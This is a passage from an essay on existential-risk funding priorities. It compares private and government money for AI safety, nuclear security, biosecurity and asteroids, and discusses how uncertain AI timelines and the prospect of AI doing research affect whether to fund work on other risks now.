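Other things being equal, the formula implies that work on a risk is worth more if the risk may come early. Suppose two catastrophes are equally likely, one in ten years and the other in 40, and people spend $50 million a year preparing for each. Total spending will be $500 million on the earlier one and $2 billion on the later one, so a dollar spent now on the earlier one does four times as much good. This is a reason to prepare for AI that could arrive in five years, and also for a pandemic that could strike next year.

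The formula fits some problems better than others. Researchers might need to work out how to align superintelligence only once, and everything they learn beforehand adds to the total. Preventing nuclear war is more like guarding a building, where last year's guards do little to protect it tonight. For a state risk like this, current yearly spending is often a better measure of neglect than total spending over many years.

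### What each field receives

The figures below cover different kinds of money, so the changes within each row are more reliable than comparisons between rows.

| Field and source of money | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety, private donors | About $50 million (2020) | About $1.85 billion (expected for 2026) |
| Biosecurity, Coefficient Giving only | $30 million (2024) | More than $150 million (2026, by September) |
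| Nuclear security, private donors | $33.5 million (2020) | $27.2 million (2021) |
| Cutting emissions, private donors | $6–10 billion (2020) | $9–16 billion (2023) |
| Planetary defence, NASA | About $150 million (2020) | About $250 million (2024) |
| Emergency vaccines and drugs, US agency BARDA | About $560 million (2020) | About $1 billion (2024) |

The AI figure for 2020 is an estimate by 80,000 Hours. The figure for 2026 is the total that the 13 funders in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gave in 2025, about $570 million. It counts some money twice because funders give to one another. More than half comes from Coefficient Giving, which says in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and building up the field, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. These totals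 leave out what AI companies spend on their own safety research.

The number of people working full-time on AI safety has grown more slowly, from about 400 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025 by one count. The only figure for nuclear risk is a crude estimate of 20,000 people, calculated by dividing an estimated $1 billion of useful government spending by a salary of $50,000.

Donors give at least 300 times as much to cut emissions, according to the ClimateWorks Foundation, as they gave to nuclear security in 2021, although Ord rated climate change and nuclear war as equal existential risks. Many climate donors are trying to prevent ordinary floods and droughts rather than the end of civilization. Planetary defence, the work of finding and deflecting asteroids, gets far less money than climate work. Even so, NASA alone spends about nine times as much on it as private donors gave to nuclear security,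 though Ord thought asteroids a thousand times less dangerous than nuclear war. Most of the increase in NASA's planetary defence spending has gone to a new telescope for finding asteroids.

### Whether funding for other risks has collapsed

The reader who told Clatterbuck that funding for existential risks other than AI had fallen dramatically was right about private money for nuclear security. *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, a prediction market question, lists yearly totals from a database of peace and security grants. They rose from $45.9 million in 2016 to $83.7 million in 2018, then fell by two-thirds to $27.2 million in 2021. Large multi-year grants can make such totals fluctuate, and the last figure may have been incomplete, since the question dates from around 2022. But even compared with 2016, the 2021 total was about 40 percent lower.

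The best-known cause is the MacArthur Foundation's exit from nuclear grantmaking, announced in 2021. The foundation made nearly 2,000 nuclear grants worth about $550 million over four decades, according to its *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World*. Its *Nuclear Challenges Capstone's Final Grantees* puts the last round of grants, from 2020 to 2023, at more than $30 million.

The size of the gap this left depends on the starting point. Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, put private funding at about $47 million a year, of which MacArthur gave about $15 million. Because Longview planned to give around $10 million a year, Toma expected the gap after 2023 to be only about $5 million. But the $47 million seems to be an average over several years, including the 2018 peak, and yearly totals had already fallen well below that figure before MacArthur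 stopped giving.

Small amounts of new money have arrived since then. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announced* (2025) says that support for nuclear research has "dwindled" and describes Carnegie as the field's largest private funder. Carnegie is contributing up to $4 million to the new consortium over two years. The consortium's first round totaled $5.4 million, about a third of what MacArthur used to give in a year.

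AI did not cause most of this fall. The steepest drop came between 2018 and 2020, before ChatGPT and before many donors expected transformative AI soon. The longer decline began decades earlier. *Reclaiming Relevance* (Persbo and Seyle, 2025) cites a count of 75 foundations making grants in international security in 1984, 55 in 1988 and 25 in 1994. AI may, however, have attracted donors who might otherwise have replaced MacArthur.

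Coefficient Giving's biosecurity funding, by contrast, has grown at least fivefold in two years. In both 2024 and 2025, it spent about 18 cents on biosecurity for every dollar it spent on AI. The 2026 figure is roughly 15 cents or more, with several months of biosecurity grants still to count. Coefficient Giving is also increasing its grants for global health and farm animals, so its AI budget has not grown by shrinking the others. AI and biosecurity funding are also becoming harder to separate, because the OpenAI Foundation counts protection against biological threats as part of its AI programme.

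So the claim holds for nuclear security and fails for biosecurity, climate and asteroids. Nuclear security funding, though, has fallen much further relative to AI alignment funding than it has in absolute terms. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving announced a single grant of $160 million to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research. Carnegie's nuclear programme gave away about the same amount, before adjusting for inflation, in more than 600 grants from 1983 to 2025.

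### What the formula gives with real figures

Ord's estimates can serve as a measure of importance. The table sets the good done by a dollar spent on AI safety at 1 and gives the other figures relative to that. The first column of results counts only private money: $1.85 billion for AI, $150 million for biosecurity and $30 million for nuclear security. The second adds $1 billion of useful government spending to biosecurity and $1 billion to nuclear security, which is one rough estimate of what governments' much larger budgets are worth.

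| Danger and measure of importance | Private money only | With government money |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemics, existential risk | 4 | 0.5 |
| Nuclear war, existential risk | 0.6 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear war, expected deaths over a century | 19 | 0.6 |

Counting government spending reverses the result for pandemics, and also for nuclear war if the aim is to save lives. Adding AI companies' safety budgets would have the opposite effect, because it would make AI less neglected. So even if two longtermists agree completely about the dangers, one who counts only private donations should prefer biosecurity to AI, while one who also counts government spending should prefer AI.

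Growth in AI funding has changed the comparison between AI and nuclear work more than a fourfold cut in the years of exposure would. Counting private money and existential risk, a dollar spent on AI risk did about 67 times as much good as a dollar spent on nuclear risk in 2020, but only 1.6 times as much at 2026 levels of AI funding. Short timelines increase the relative value of AI work again. For someone sure that AI will arrive this decade, AI threatens about 60 times as many expected deaths as nuclear war does, but work on AI risk also receives about 60 times as much private funding, so the two differences almost exactly cancel.

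These results take the logarithmic formula literally, and there are three good reasons not to.

### Returns that rise before they fall

The formula fails when a field is very small. It implies that the first dollar is almost infinitely valuable, but one dollar is too little to pay anyone to negotiate with a nuclear power. A field may need some minimum of people, ideas and institutions before extra money achieves much, so returns can rise for a while before they fall.

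AI safety seems to have grown like this. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) describes the field as initially short of both talented people and a clear strategy. In 2019 Coefficient Giving granted $250,000 to the student project that became MATS, a research training programme whose first cohort had five fellows. MATS now trains around 100 people at a time, several times a year, and reports that more than 80 percent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Judging the 2019 grant by its immediate results would have missed most of its value, as Cotton-Barratt's growth model predicts.

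Returns can also improve because the problem changes. By early 2025, more capable models had made AI safety experiments easier, and the main shortages were money and people rather than useful lines of research. Coefficient Giving more than tripled its grants for technical safety that year, from $46 million to $157 million. Under the formula, tripling a field's resources should cut the value of the next dollar by two-thirds, but better experiments could have offset some of that loss. Coefficient Giving says it still finds many projects worth funding and is mainly short of staff to assess them. But it is judging its own grants, and a funder can find plenty of good projects even if each is somewhat less valuable than the last.

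Nuclear security is an old field, so there is less reason to expect increasing returns than in a new one. But it could still have shrunk below the size at which it works well. Toma argues that large multi-year grants let organisations hire good people and take risks, while small ones can keep an organisation on "philanthropic life-support" for years without letting it do its best work. If so, $5 million spread thinly might achieve little, and $50 million might achieve more than ten times as much.

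The letter from Coefficient Giving's chief executive describes a related problem with comparing marginal dollars. In principle, a foundation should move money between causes until the last dollar does the same good in each. But many of Coefficient Giving's best grants went to organisations that did not exist until its staff recruited a founder, so the projects already asking for money can be a poor guide to what a determined funder could achieve in a neglected field.

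### Which government money counts

The $1 billion of useful government spending is the weakest number in the calculation. Toma compares private donors' $42 million with the $63.4 billion that the US government spends each year on its nuclear forces. That government money buys weapons, and people dispute whether it makes war more or less likely. But if even a thousandth of it reduced the risk, through safer warheads or better warning systems, that would be more than private donors give.

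A donor should count only the money that does the same job as the grant. Governments spend most of their nuclear-risk money on stopping terrorists and additional countries from getting the bomb, which does little to prevent war between existing nuclear powers. Private money can pay for unofficial talks when governments are not speaking, or for research that criticises official policy. If only $100 million of government money overlaps with such work, the nuclear figure for existential risk rises from 0.02 to 0.14. That is still well below the figure for AI, but the nuclear figure for expected deaths rises from 0.6 to more than 4.

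In pandemic work, too, a vaccine agency with $1 billion a year may leave a donor little to add to vaccine development but spend nothing on cleaner air in offices. A donor therefore learns less from how neglected a whole field is than from how neglected a particular project is.

### Neglected because it is hard

Donors may also have left nuclear work because it was not achieving enough. Persbo and Seyle report that MacArthur's board had wanted to halt the production of weapons-usable nuclear material and eliminate existing stocks by 2025, but decided that this was no longer realistic. Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding* reports the foundation's own account that the programme was always time-limited and that the decision to wind it down followed a midpoint review. Doubts about the field go back at least to 2001, when a MacArthur vice-president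 said that many analysts thought private support "probably did not have a major impact" on the end of the Cold War.

If a problem is hard, doubling its funding adds less to the chance of success, and a low budget no longer suggests that extra money would be good value. In the example of the two risks, the small one loses its threefold advantage if doubling its resources solves less than a third of the share that doubling the large one's resources would solve of the large one.

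MacArthur's failure is limited evidence about other nuclear projects, because eliminating every stock of weapons-usable material in a few years needs the consent of every government that has some, while a crisis channel needs the consent of only two. Toma credits the field with helping to bring about New START, the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran and a series of summits on securing nuclear material. Nuclear experts can succeed, then, but their successes may not last. The United States left the Iran deal in 2018, and New START has expired.

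The worsening relations that make nuclear war more likely also make treaties harder to negotiate. A funder might respond by leaving the field, or by funding work that does not need a treaty, such as unofficial talks or research for a later government to use. The consortium had far more promising proposals than it could fund, so good projects do not seem to have run out. But its members had already decided that the field was worth supporting, and a proposal can be promising without doing more good than a grant for AI safety.

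## Allowing for AI that arrives later than expected

The arms-control specialist expects AI to transform the world in about five years, but she can't be sure, and her hotline would be very useful if that took thirty. A foundation that closes its nuclear programme because it expects AI soon could also be wrong about the timing, and by the time it found out, the experts it used to pay might have left the field.

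### How wide the forecasts are

In *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought in March 2026, Toby Ord argues that people should hold broad timelines rather than short or long ones, because the evidence is too weak to settle on a date. His median for transformative AI is 2038, and he gives it a one in ten chance of arriving before about 2029 and the same chance of arriving after about 2126. By "transformative" he means AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned, and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.

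Ord's main reason is that well-informed people disagree. Anyone with a narrow range has to think it very unlikely that the experts who disagree with them see the matter more clearly. Ord adds that many experts have wide ranges themselves, including some with a reputation for short timelines. In early 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI to match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gave only a 27 percent chance that it would happen by then. His median was 2030, and he saw at least a one in ten chance that it would take until after 2050. He gave 28 percent to the current presidential term, 35 percent to the next, 13 percent to the one after that and 24 percent to everything later, so on his estimates anyone who planned only for the most likely term would have about a two in three chance of being wrong.

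By August some of these ranges had narrowed. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when a leading AI company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. This would probably happen some time before AI transformed the world.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
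| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three largely agree about how soon it could happen but differ over how long it could take, with 40 years between the earliest and latest dates in the last column. Halstead's model gave a 70 percent chance of full coding automation by January 2030, but Halstead thought this too confident and lowered it to 60 percent, partly to allow for things the model might have missed.

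Three months later, the forecasts moved again after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI's own contribution. In August, even the most aggressive of the three forecasters' models had given less than a 4 percent chance of a boost that large from AI by November. Lifland and colleagues now all think that AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027. They put the chance that AI can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent, which leaves a 35 to 65 percent chance that it takes longer. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that timelines should shorten but puts the chance that AI able to replace human researchers arrives in 2027 at a little under 50 percent.

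The AI Futures Project's forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, though its staff want governments to do so. A funder using the forecasts has to account for that possibility separately. If there is a 20 percent chance of a halt that delays AI by 15 years, the average wait is three years longer than the forecasts imply.

### Why the average matters more than the median

When a danger is about the same every year, the expected length of exposure to it is the mean time until AI arrives, and a few very late possibilities can pull the mean far above the median. Take someone who gives a 60 percent chance to AI arriving in 5 years, 25 percent to 15 years and 15 percent to 60 years. The median is 5 years, but the mean is

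0.60 × 5 + 0.25 × 15 + 0.15 × 60 = 15.75 years

More than half of that comes from the 60-year case, which this person thinks unlikely.

At the nuclear experts' median risk of 0.25 percent a year, the chance of a nuclear catastrophe over five years is 1.2 percent. Averaging over all three cases gives 3.8 percent, about three times as much. The difference is greater for the hotline, which takes five years to open. It would have no useful years if AI arrives at the median date, 10 in the middle case and 55 in the late one, for an average of 10.75.

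Ord's forecast has the same shape. His median is 12 years away, and his figures imply a mean of at least 16 years. The mean is probably a good deal higher.

However, people in 2060 can work on preventing a nuclear war in 2070, so the distant years count in favour of a project today only if its effects last that long, and few projects' effects do. If the hotline would be obsolete 20 years after it opened, its average useful life falls from 10.75 years to 5.5, which is still much better than nothing.

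With this limit, a funder also doesn't need to choose an exact date for the late case. Changing it from 60 years to 100 would raise the mean from 15.75 years to 21.75, and nobody has evidence that could tell those two dates apart. A project that lasts only 20 years is worth the same either way, and its value depends instead on the chance that AI takes more than a decade or two.

### Forecasters have mostly expected too little

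The best evidence against a long wait is that forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, compared the past 18 months with what people had predicted. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Someone who assumed that what the leaders expected within six months would take six to 18 months would have predicted well.

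Some of the forecasts were far too conservative. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a major open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium problems in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had given AI a 7 percent chance of solving a problem as hard as the Millennium ones by the end of 2027. He had also predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most predictions, but models had reached 94 percent by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

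Forecasters did better in other comparisons. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median prediction in one survey for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7. But even this fairly accurate group underestimated progress on other tests, with predictions 20 points too low for hacking skill and about 13 points too low for simple computer tasks.

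This record weakens Ord's argument from disagreement. If the side predicting later arrival has been wrong more often, an average that gives both sides equal weight will be too late. But forecasters also learn from their mistakes. Todd says he had expected progress to fall back towards its slower pre-2024 pace, and that his predictions improved once he corrected this. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median superforecaster expects AI to complete eight-hour software tasks four times out of five by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert expects. A funder who shortens a recent forecast because older ones predicted slower progress than occurred may be counting the same evidence twice.

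Faster progress on benchmarks doesn't necessarily shorten the average wait by much either. If the early case in the example came in two years instead of five, the mean would fall only from 15.75 years to about 14. If the chance of the 60-year case instead fell from 15 percent to 5, and the early case became 10 points more likely, the mean would fall to about 10. Todd's results therefore matter most if they make a very long delay less likely. They are strong evidence against one possible cause of such a delay, that today's methods are about to stop working, but little evidence about whether a treaty will halt development, a war will destroy the chip factories, or institutions will take decades to change. Todd also notes that most forecasters expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now, and they were right.

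Opinion about when transformative AI will arrive has swung much more than the pace of AI progress. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes how timelines shortened when the first reasoning models appeared in late 2024, how scepticism returned during 2025, and how in early 2026 many experts suddenly began predicting an imminent intelligence explosion. Throughout this period, AI became a bit more useful each month. A foundation that closed its nuclear programme when timelines first shortened and reopened it when scepticism returned would have paid for both changes and learned little.

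### Whether effort does more good if AI comes early

So far each scenario has counted in proportion to its probability. Many people who work on AI give the early scenarios extra weight, because the same effort may achieve more in them. Ord partly agrees. He recommends hedging, which means preparing for early AI somewhat more than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least ready for it. He thinks governments and academics hedge too little. He suspects that people who already specialise in AI risk may have gone beyond hedging to betting, which means acting as though early AI were certain, though he admits that it is hard to see everything they are working on.

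How much extra weight early AI deserves depends on the work. Forethought defines "leverage" as how much good an effort does if a given scenario happens. Leverage is high if AI arrives early, because few people are working on the problem yet and the danger of an AI takeover is greater. But a later date gives those people time to learn more and gather resources. If their numbers grow by 10 to 25 percent a year, the rate Forethought reports for the effective altruism community, there will be two to six times as many of them after eight years. They might also be able to hire thousands of AI researchers.

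Forethought's two researchers estimate that a future without an AI takeover would also be about 30 to 50 percent better if companies automate AI research by 2035 rather than by 2027. So someone who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the later scenario would need to cut it by up to 1.5 points in the earlier one to do as much good. Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers can probably manage that, but donors probably can't, because large sums are hard to spend well quickly.

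Work to prevent AI takeover has the most leverage if AI is two to ten years away. Direct work is best suited to the near end of that range, and funding to the far end. Work on making the future better, for example by preventing coups, has the most leverage if AI is more than ten years away, because humanity is then more likely to avoid a takeover and benefit from the improvement. Forethought calls this a rough research note and is not very confident in it.

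A post on the blog Multiplier gives more weight to early AI. It starts with the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's view of when people will make the most important decisions about AI, then triples the weight of decisions made before 2029 and divides the weight of those made after 2036 by three.

| When the important decisions happen | Greenblatt's estimate | After weighting for leverage |
|---|---|---|
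| Before 2029 | 15% | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 13% |

The weights can reverse a decision. The post gives the example of a two-year master's degree that would make someone 40 percent more effective in AI policy afterwards. The degree is worth taking on Greenblatt's estimate, but with the extra weights it is better to start work at once. The numbers behind this are weak, because the post adapted them from a 2024 staff survey that asked a slightly different question, and it says they may be "totally wrong". Even taken at face value, they leave more than half the weight on decisions after 2028, so they support a strong hedge rather than a bet on the next two years.

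Both arguments are about work on AI, and only parts of them apply to nuclear war or pandemics. Work on early AI gets much of its leverage from the fact that many more people will work on AI later, which by Cotton-Barratt's formula makes present work on late AI less valuable. There is no sign of a similar influx into nuclear policy, where governments have worked for eighty years and private funding has shrunk. The advantage of working on a familiar world does apply to other risks. For example, it is easier to design a crisis exercise for the leaders and missiles of 2027 than for those of 2045. Governments would also be less prepared to avoid a war over AI if it arrived early, so work on that danger deserves extra weight, though work on false alarms does not.

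Preventing a nuclear war may even be more valuable if AI arrives late. It does more for the long-term future if AI does not take over afterwards, and Forethought thinks a takeover is less likely when AI comes later. If the chance of avoiding a takeover were 50 percent with AI in five years and 90 percent with AI in 60, each year of protection from nuclear war would be worth almost twice as much in the late scenario, provided that the future without a takeover were equally good in both. But one Forethought researcher rates that future a third lower if companies automate AI research by 2045 than if they do so by 2027, which would cancel much of the advantage. Another rates the two about the same.

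A nuclear funder could still apply the threefold weights to see how much they matter. The next table compares a project that starts at once, such as safer missile procedures, with the five-year hotline, using the earlier 60, 25 and 15 percent chances. "Early AI favoured" means that the 5-year case gets three times its normal weight and the 60-year case a third. The last column shows how much more the hotline must achieve in each year of use to match the quick project's value.

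| Assumption | Average useful years, quick project | Average useful years, hotline | Hotline must be better by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities only | 15.75 | 10.75 | 1.5 |
| Probabilities only, neither lasts over 20 years | 9.75 | 5.5 | 1.8 |
| Early AI favoured | 7.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Early AI favoured, neither lasts over 20 years | 6.5 | 1.7 | 3.9 |

If a funder were certain that transformative AI would arrive in five years, no advantage would be large enough to justify a project that takes longer than that to pay off. For a less certain funder, slow projects can still be worth funding if they are sufficiently better than faster ones. Ord says that a person's best option is often several times better than their second best. He guesses that if the best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be the best about half the time after accounting for the chance that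 AI arrives first.

### What to keep in case AI is late

Ord gives writing a book as an example of a slow project. A book takes about five years to have a real effect, including the time to plan, sell, write and publish it and for people to read it. He had thought there was no time for another after *The Precipice*. But he sees only a one in five chance of transformative AI within five years, so a new book would keep about 80 percent of its value. The hotline would lose more than 20 percent, because its benefits build up year by year and AI could cut them short at any point.

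The same reasoning suggests keeping the nuclear and biosecurity projects that would be expensive or slow to restart. Forethought warns that putting off work for late AI sometimes has drawbacks. Spending is easy to put off, since a foundation can leave its money invested until 2032, but skills are much harder to preserve. In the 2000s the United States needed to make Fogbank, the code name for a classified nuclear warhead material it had last produced in the 1980s. It had kept few records, and nearly everyone who knew the process had retired or left. Relearning it took years and cost tens of millions of dollars. Inspections can be as hard to revive. American and Russian inspectors stopped visiting each other's nuclear bases in March 2020 because of Covid, and they still had not returned when Russia suspended its part in the New START treaty three years later.

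Suppose a core team of experts costs $2 million a year to keep together, or $10 million over five years, and rebuilding it from nothing would cost $40 million, including the harm done in its absence. Keeping the team is then worthwhile if there is more than a 25 percent chance that AI will not transform the world within those five years, even if the team achieves nothing in the meantime. The person in the example puts that chance at 40 percent, and Ord puts it at about 80. Someone who was 90 percent sure of transformative AI within five years would let the team go unless it was also doing useful work now.

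The team should not depend too heavily on present circumstances. Ord points out that nine years ago there were no large language models, and that by 2035 China may lead in chips and today's AI companies may have failed. A team that knows how to verify a treaty, or how to set up a crisis channel between governments that distrust each other, will be more useful in that world than one whose main asset is its contacts in the current administration.

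People can hedge in different ways. Ord told Wiblin that he could not rule out transformative AI within nine months, but he still wants different people to specialise in different dates. If most funders prepare for AI in 2027, good projects for 2040 may go unfunded. A small foundation might therefore do the most good by funding nuclear work suited to a late transition, if hardly anyone else does, even if it disagrees with Ord about the most likely date.

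Mowshowitz considers a plan bad if it needs AI to take longer than a year, or if it assumes everything happens in 2027 and has no fallback. Few nuclear projects could avoid the first problem, but the specialist can get closer by building her hotline in stages. She could start with the one-year agreement between duty officers and, if AI still hasn't changed everything, use the trust it has built to negotiate the permanent line.

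## Leaving research on other risks for AI to do

If AI will soon do a year's research in a day, then research done now on vaccines or asteroid deflection adds little, and the money would do more good on work that cannot wait. For example, a virologist could spend years searching for a vaccine against a whole family of viruses, only for AI to find a better one in an afternoon.

*Humanity's Last Prowess* takes this argument nearly to its limit, claiming that anything unconnected with AGI "is a waste of time at this point" because AGI will speed up all other technologies. But it still lists preventing a world war as worthwhile, because people have to survive until AGI arrives.

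In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) make the narrower claim that paying more people to search for drugs by hand has limited value if AI that can replace human researchers comes soon. They expect such AI to produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years, so those people's discoveries would matter only until AI could make them too.

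### A break-even rule

Research now is worth its cost if the harm it averts before AI could deliver the same result exceeds the saving from waiting:

harm averted per year × years of head start > cost now − cost with AI

The head start ends when people can use AI's result, which may be years after AI arrives. Suppose a vaccine needs three years of research, costing $200 million, and then three years of trials and manufacturing, so it would be ready in year six. AI arrives in year five and does the same research almost at once for $20 million, but trials and manufacturing take as long as before, so its vaccine is ready in year eight. If the vaccine averts $50 million of harm a year, the human researchers' two-year head start averts $100 million, which is less than the $180 million that waiting would save.

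They need a head start of 3.6 years to break even, so the research is worth doing now only if AI is more than about six and a half years away. If AI could also cut the trials and manufacturing to one year, both vaccines would be ready in year six, and starting early would achieve nothing.

The rule can give a government and a donor opposite answers. Ord's estimate for asteroids implies about 80 expected deaths a year. Suppose research on deflection would lead to a system that halved this number five years before AI could. Those five years would save 200 lives in expectation. At the $11.8 million per life that the US government uses for road safety, it could justify spending up to $2.4 billion more than the AI version would cost. A donor who can save a life with malaria nets for $4,500 should pay no more than $900,000 extra.

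Nobody can be sure that AI will do the work in time. *Which questions can't we punt?* argues for deferring work on later problems in AI strategy, the study of how people should handle the AI transition. It guesses that AI could multiply the capacity for such research a hundredfold in about five years, which could make today's work on those problems almost worthless. Ord replied that a 50 percent chance of this only halves the value of present work, so a person's best project would often still be their best. A 90 percent chance would cut the value to a tenth, but Ord thought it hard to be that confident about most topics.

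A reply to Ord disputed the 90 percent figure. It suggested that someone living before the industrial revolution could have safely predicted that people would be much better at thinking about space strategy by the time anyone reached the moon. It added that research done in case AI does not help should suit a world without that help. A funder hedging in this way would choose the vaccine that people would most need in 2040 if they still had to design vaccines themselves.

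Anyone who put off research whenever it would be easier later would never start. *Which questions can't we punt?* accepts that even in the middle of an intelligence explosion, waiting a little longer would bring more and better researchers. The break-even rule avoids endless delay by counting the harm done in the meantime. The post also recommends a small effort even on topics that people mostly put off, in case they have misjudged what can wait.

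### Ord's reasons for working early or late

*The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord 2014), written long before anyone could hand research to AI, gives one reason to work on a risk later and four reasons to work on it earlier.

The reason to delay research is that people foresee distant problems poorly. A researcher who starts decades ahead may study the wrong danger or the wrong part of it, or may do work that other people would have done anyway or that later tools would have made easy. The argument for leaving research to AI is an extreme case of this last possibility, in which the later tool does the research itself.

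Three of the reasons for working early concern preparation. Course setting means finding out whether a field is heading in the wrong direction, which saves more effort the sooner someone does it. Self-improvement means gaining skills, influence or better ways of working, which people can use for longer if they gain them early. Growth means using labour or money to get more of it later. Ord thought an hour spent building a movement early might eventually produce a hundred hours of work.

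The remaining reason is what Ord called serial depth. Some work has to happen in order, as builders must finish one floor of a skyscraper before starting the next, so hiring more people late in the project cannot make up for lost time. Ord was least sure how much this reason mattered, since examples from business suggested a head start of a couple of years at most.

In 2014, surveyed experts gave an even chance of human-level AI by 2040 or 2050. With so much time left, Ord thought research on a specific risk could easily be worth less than a tenth as much now as later, while work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much now as later. He therefore recommended about a decade of mostly preparatory work, with more research on specific risks in the following decades.

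That decade is over, and if AI is close, several of these reasons are now stronger or weaker. Recruiting students who need five years of training achieves little if AI arrives as they finish. Nearsightedness is also less of a problem for a danger that could strike by 2030, because researchers can already see much of what it would involve. Both changes favour direct work now on dangers that could arrive before AI can help, such as an engineered pandemic. But if AI could do the research before anyone needs the answer, the prospect of better tools is a much stronger reason to wait than it was in 2014.

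These reasons also apply more to some hazards than to others. Nearsightedness is a small problem for asteroid research, because the physics of deflecting an asteroid will be the same in 2050. Serial depth matters more for vaccines than Ord's business examples suggest, because finding out whether a vaccine still protects people after five years takes five years, however many researchers are available.

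People also become better researchers by doing research. *You should delay engineering heavy research* advises people in AI safety to postpone engineering-heavy projects because AI will soon do the engineering easily. But its author, looking back on a year of papers, reports becoming a better researcher, partly by doing such projects. If human experts will have to judge what AI produces, some of them need that practice beforehand.

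### What can wait for superintelligence

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue against the view that people need only align superintelligence and can then let it solve everything else, but they agree that some problems can wait. Nanotechnology, for instance, will probably come late in the intelligence explosion, so they see limited value in preparing for it now beyond having a few people who understand it.

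Other problems will arrive before AI can deal with them. MacAskill and Moorhouse include highly destructive technologies, such as new biological weapons, among these. If AI helps someone design a virus in 2028, a vaccine designed by better AI in 2030 would come too late for the first outbreak.

Some opportunities will also close early. Rules made now can last a long time, as the main treaty on outer space has for nearly 60 years. Negotiating a treaty or training officials takes years, and superintelligence might not shorten that much. Rivals may also be more willing to make a deal while neither knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed fifth of the world's power to a one in five chance of all of it, but once either had won, it would have no reason to share. Similarly, two nuclear powers might agree not to use AI to hunt each other's submarines while neither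 can, but one might refuse once it can.

Early work can also make AI useful sooner or let more people use it. Researchers can collect data that a future model will need. Governments can change the purchasing and privacy rules that stop officials from using the best models. Otherwise, a health ministry might have to respond to an outbreak with worse AI tools than the public has.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up mathematics, computer science and computational biology the most, with slower gains where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development. Official timetables also cause delays. US regulators held a key meeting on the first Covid vaccine almost a month after its makers announced the trial results, possibly because the law requires 15 days' public notice of such meetings.

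People would also have to make decisions faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the past century's events squeezed into ten years. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, thought a decision within 24 hours would have been much riskier. Leaders in such a decade would have little time to commission a study of crisis communications, even if AI could write it in a minute, and less time to agree with a rival on its recommendations.

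Even a project that cannot wait is worth funding only if it can finish before AI arrives or will still be valuable afterwards.

### Testing whether AI could solve the problem

The Rethink Priorities team that criticised the bottleneck argument also suggested a test for whether AI is likely to solve a problem. Part of the test is to count the kinds of obstacle, which may be scientific, economic, political or cultural, and consider how good AI is likely to be at overcoming each. The team is most confident about AI's ability to invent things and least confident about its ability to bring about political and cultural change.

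Even a very capable system can fail if it has to overcome several obstacles. If AI had an 80 percent chance of overcoming each of four independent obstacles, it would have only a 41 percent chance of overcoming all of them. The team gives HIV as an example. Scientists have invented excellent treatments, but political changes in the United States have removed much of the money and organisation that delivered them to patients abroad.

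Another part of the test is whether opponents will gain from AI. Nobody is using AI to make malaria more resistant to drugs, but factory farms and animal advocates can both use it. Finally, the team considers how soon a project would bring benefits, since AI can't overtake benefits that arrive before it does.

The table applies the test to four kinds of work on other risks.

| Project | Main obstacles | Opponents who gain from AI | What AI could do later | What people need to do now |
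|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine design | Invention, trials, approval, public trust | Anyone designing a virus to evade vaccines | Search for candidates | Prepare trials and factories, study how long immunity lasts |
| Stockpiles of masks and drugs | Money, political attention | Few | Predict what to buy | Buy supplies and replace them as they expire |
| Nuclear test-ban treaty | Politics | Weapons designers who want to avoid detection | Tell explosions from earthquakes | Win over governments |
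| Asteroid surveys | Telescopes, observing time | None | Search the images | Build telescopes and take the images |

The case for waiting for AI is weakest for stockpiles, because they need hardly any research. The US government gave out about 85 million protective masks from its stockpile during the 2009 flu pandemic and had not replaced most of them when Covid arrived, even though manufacturers already knew how to make them. A stockpile also begins to protect people as soon as it is in the warehouse, long before anything AI might invent could.

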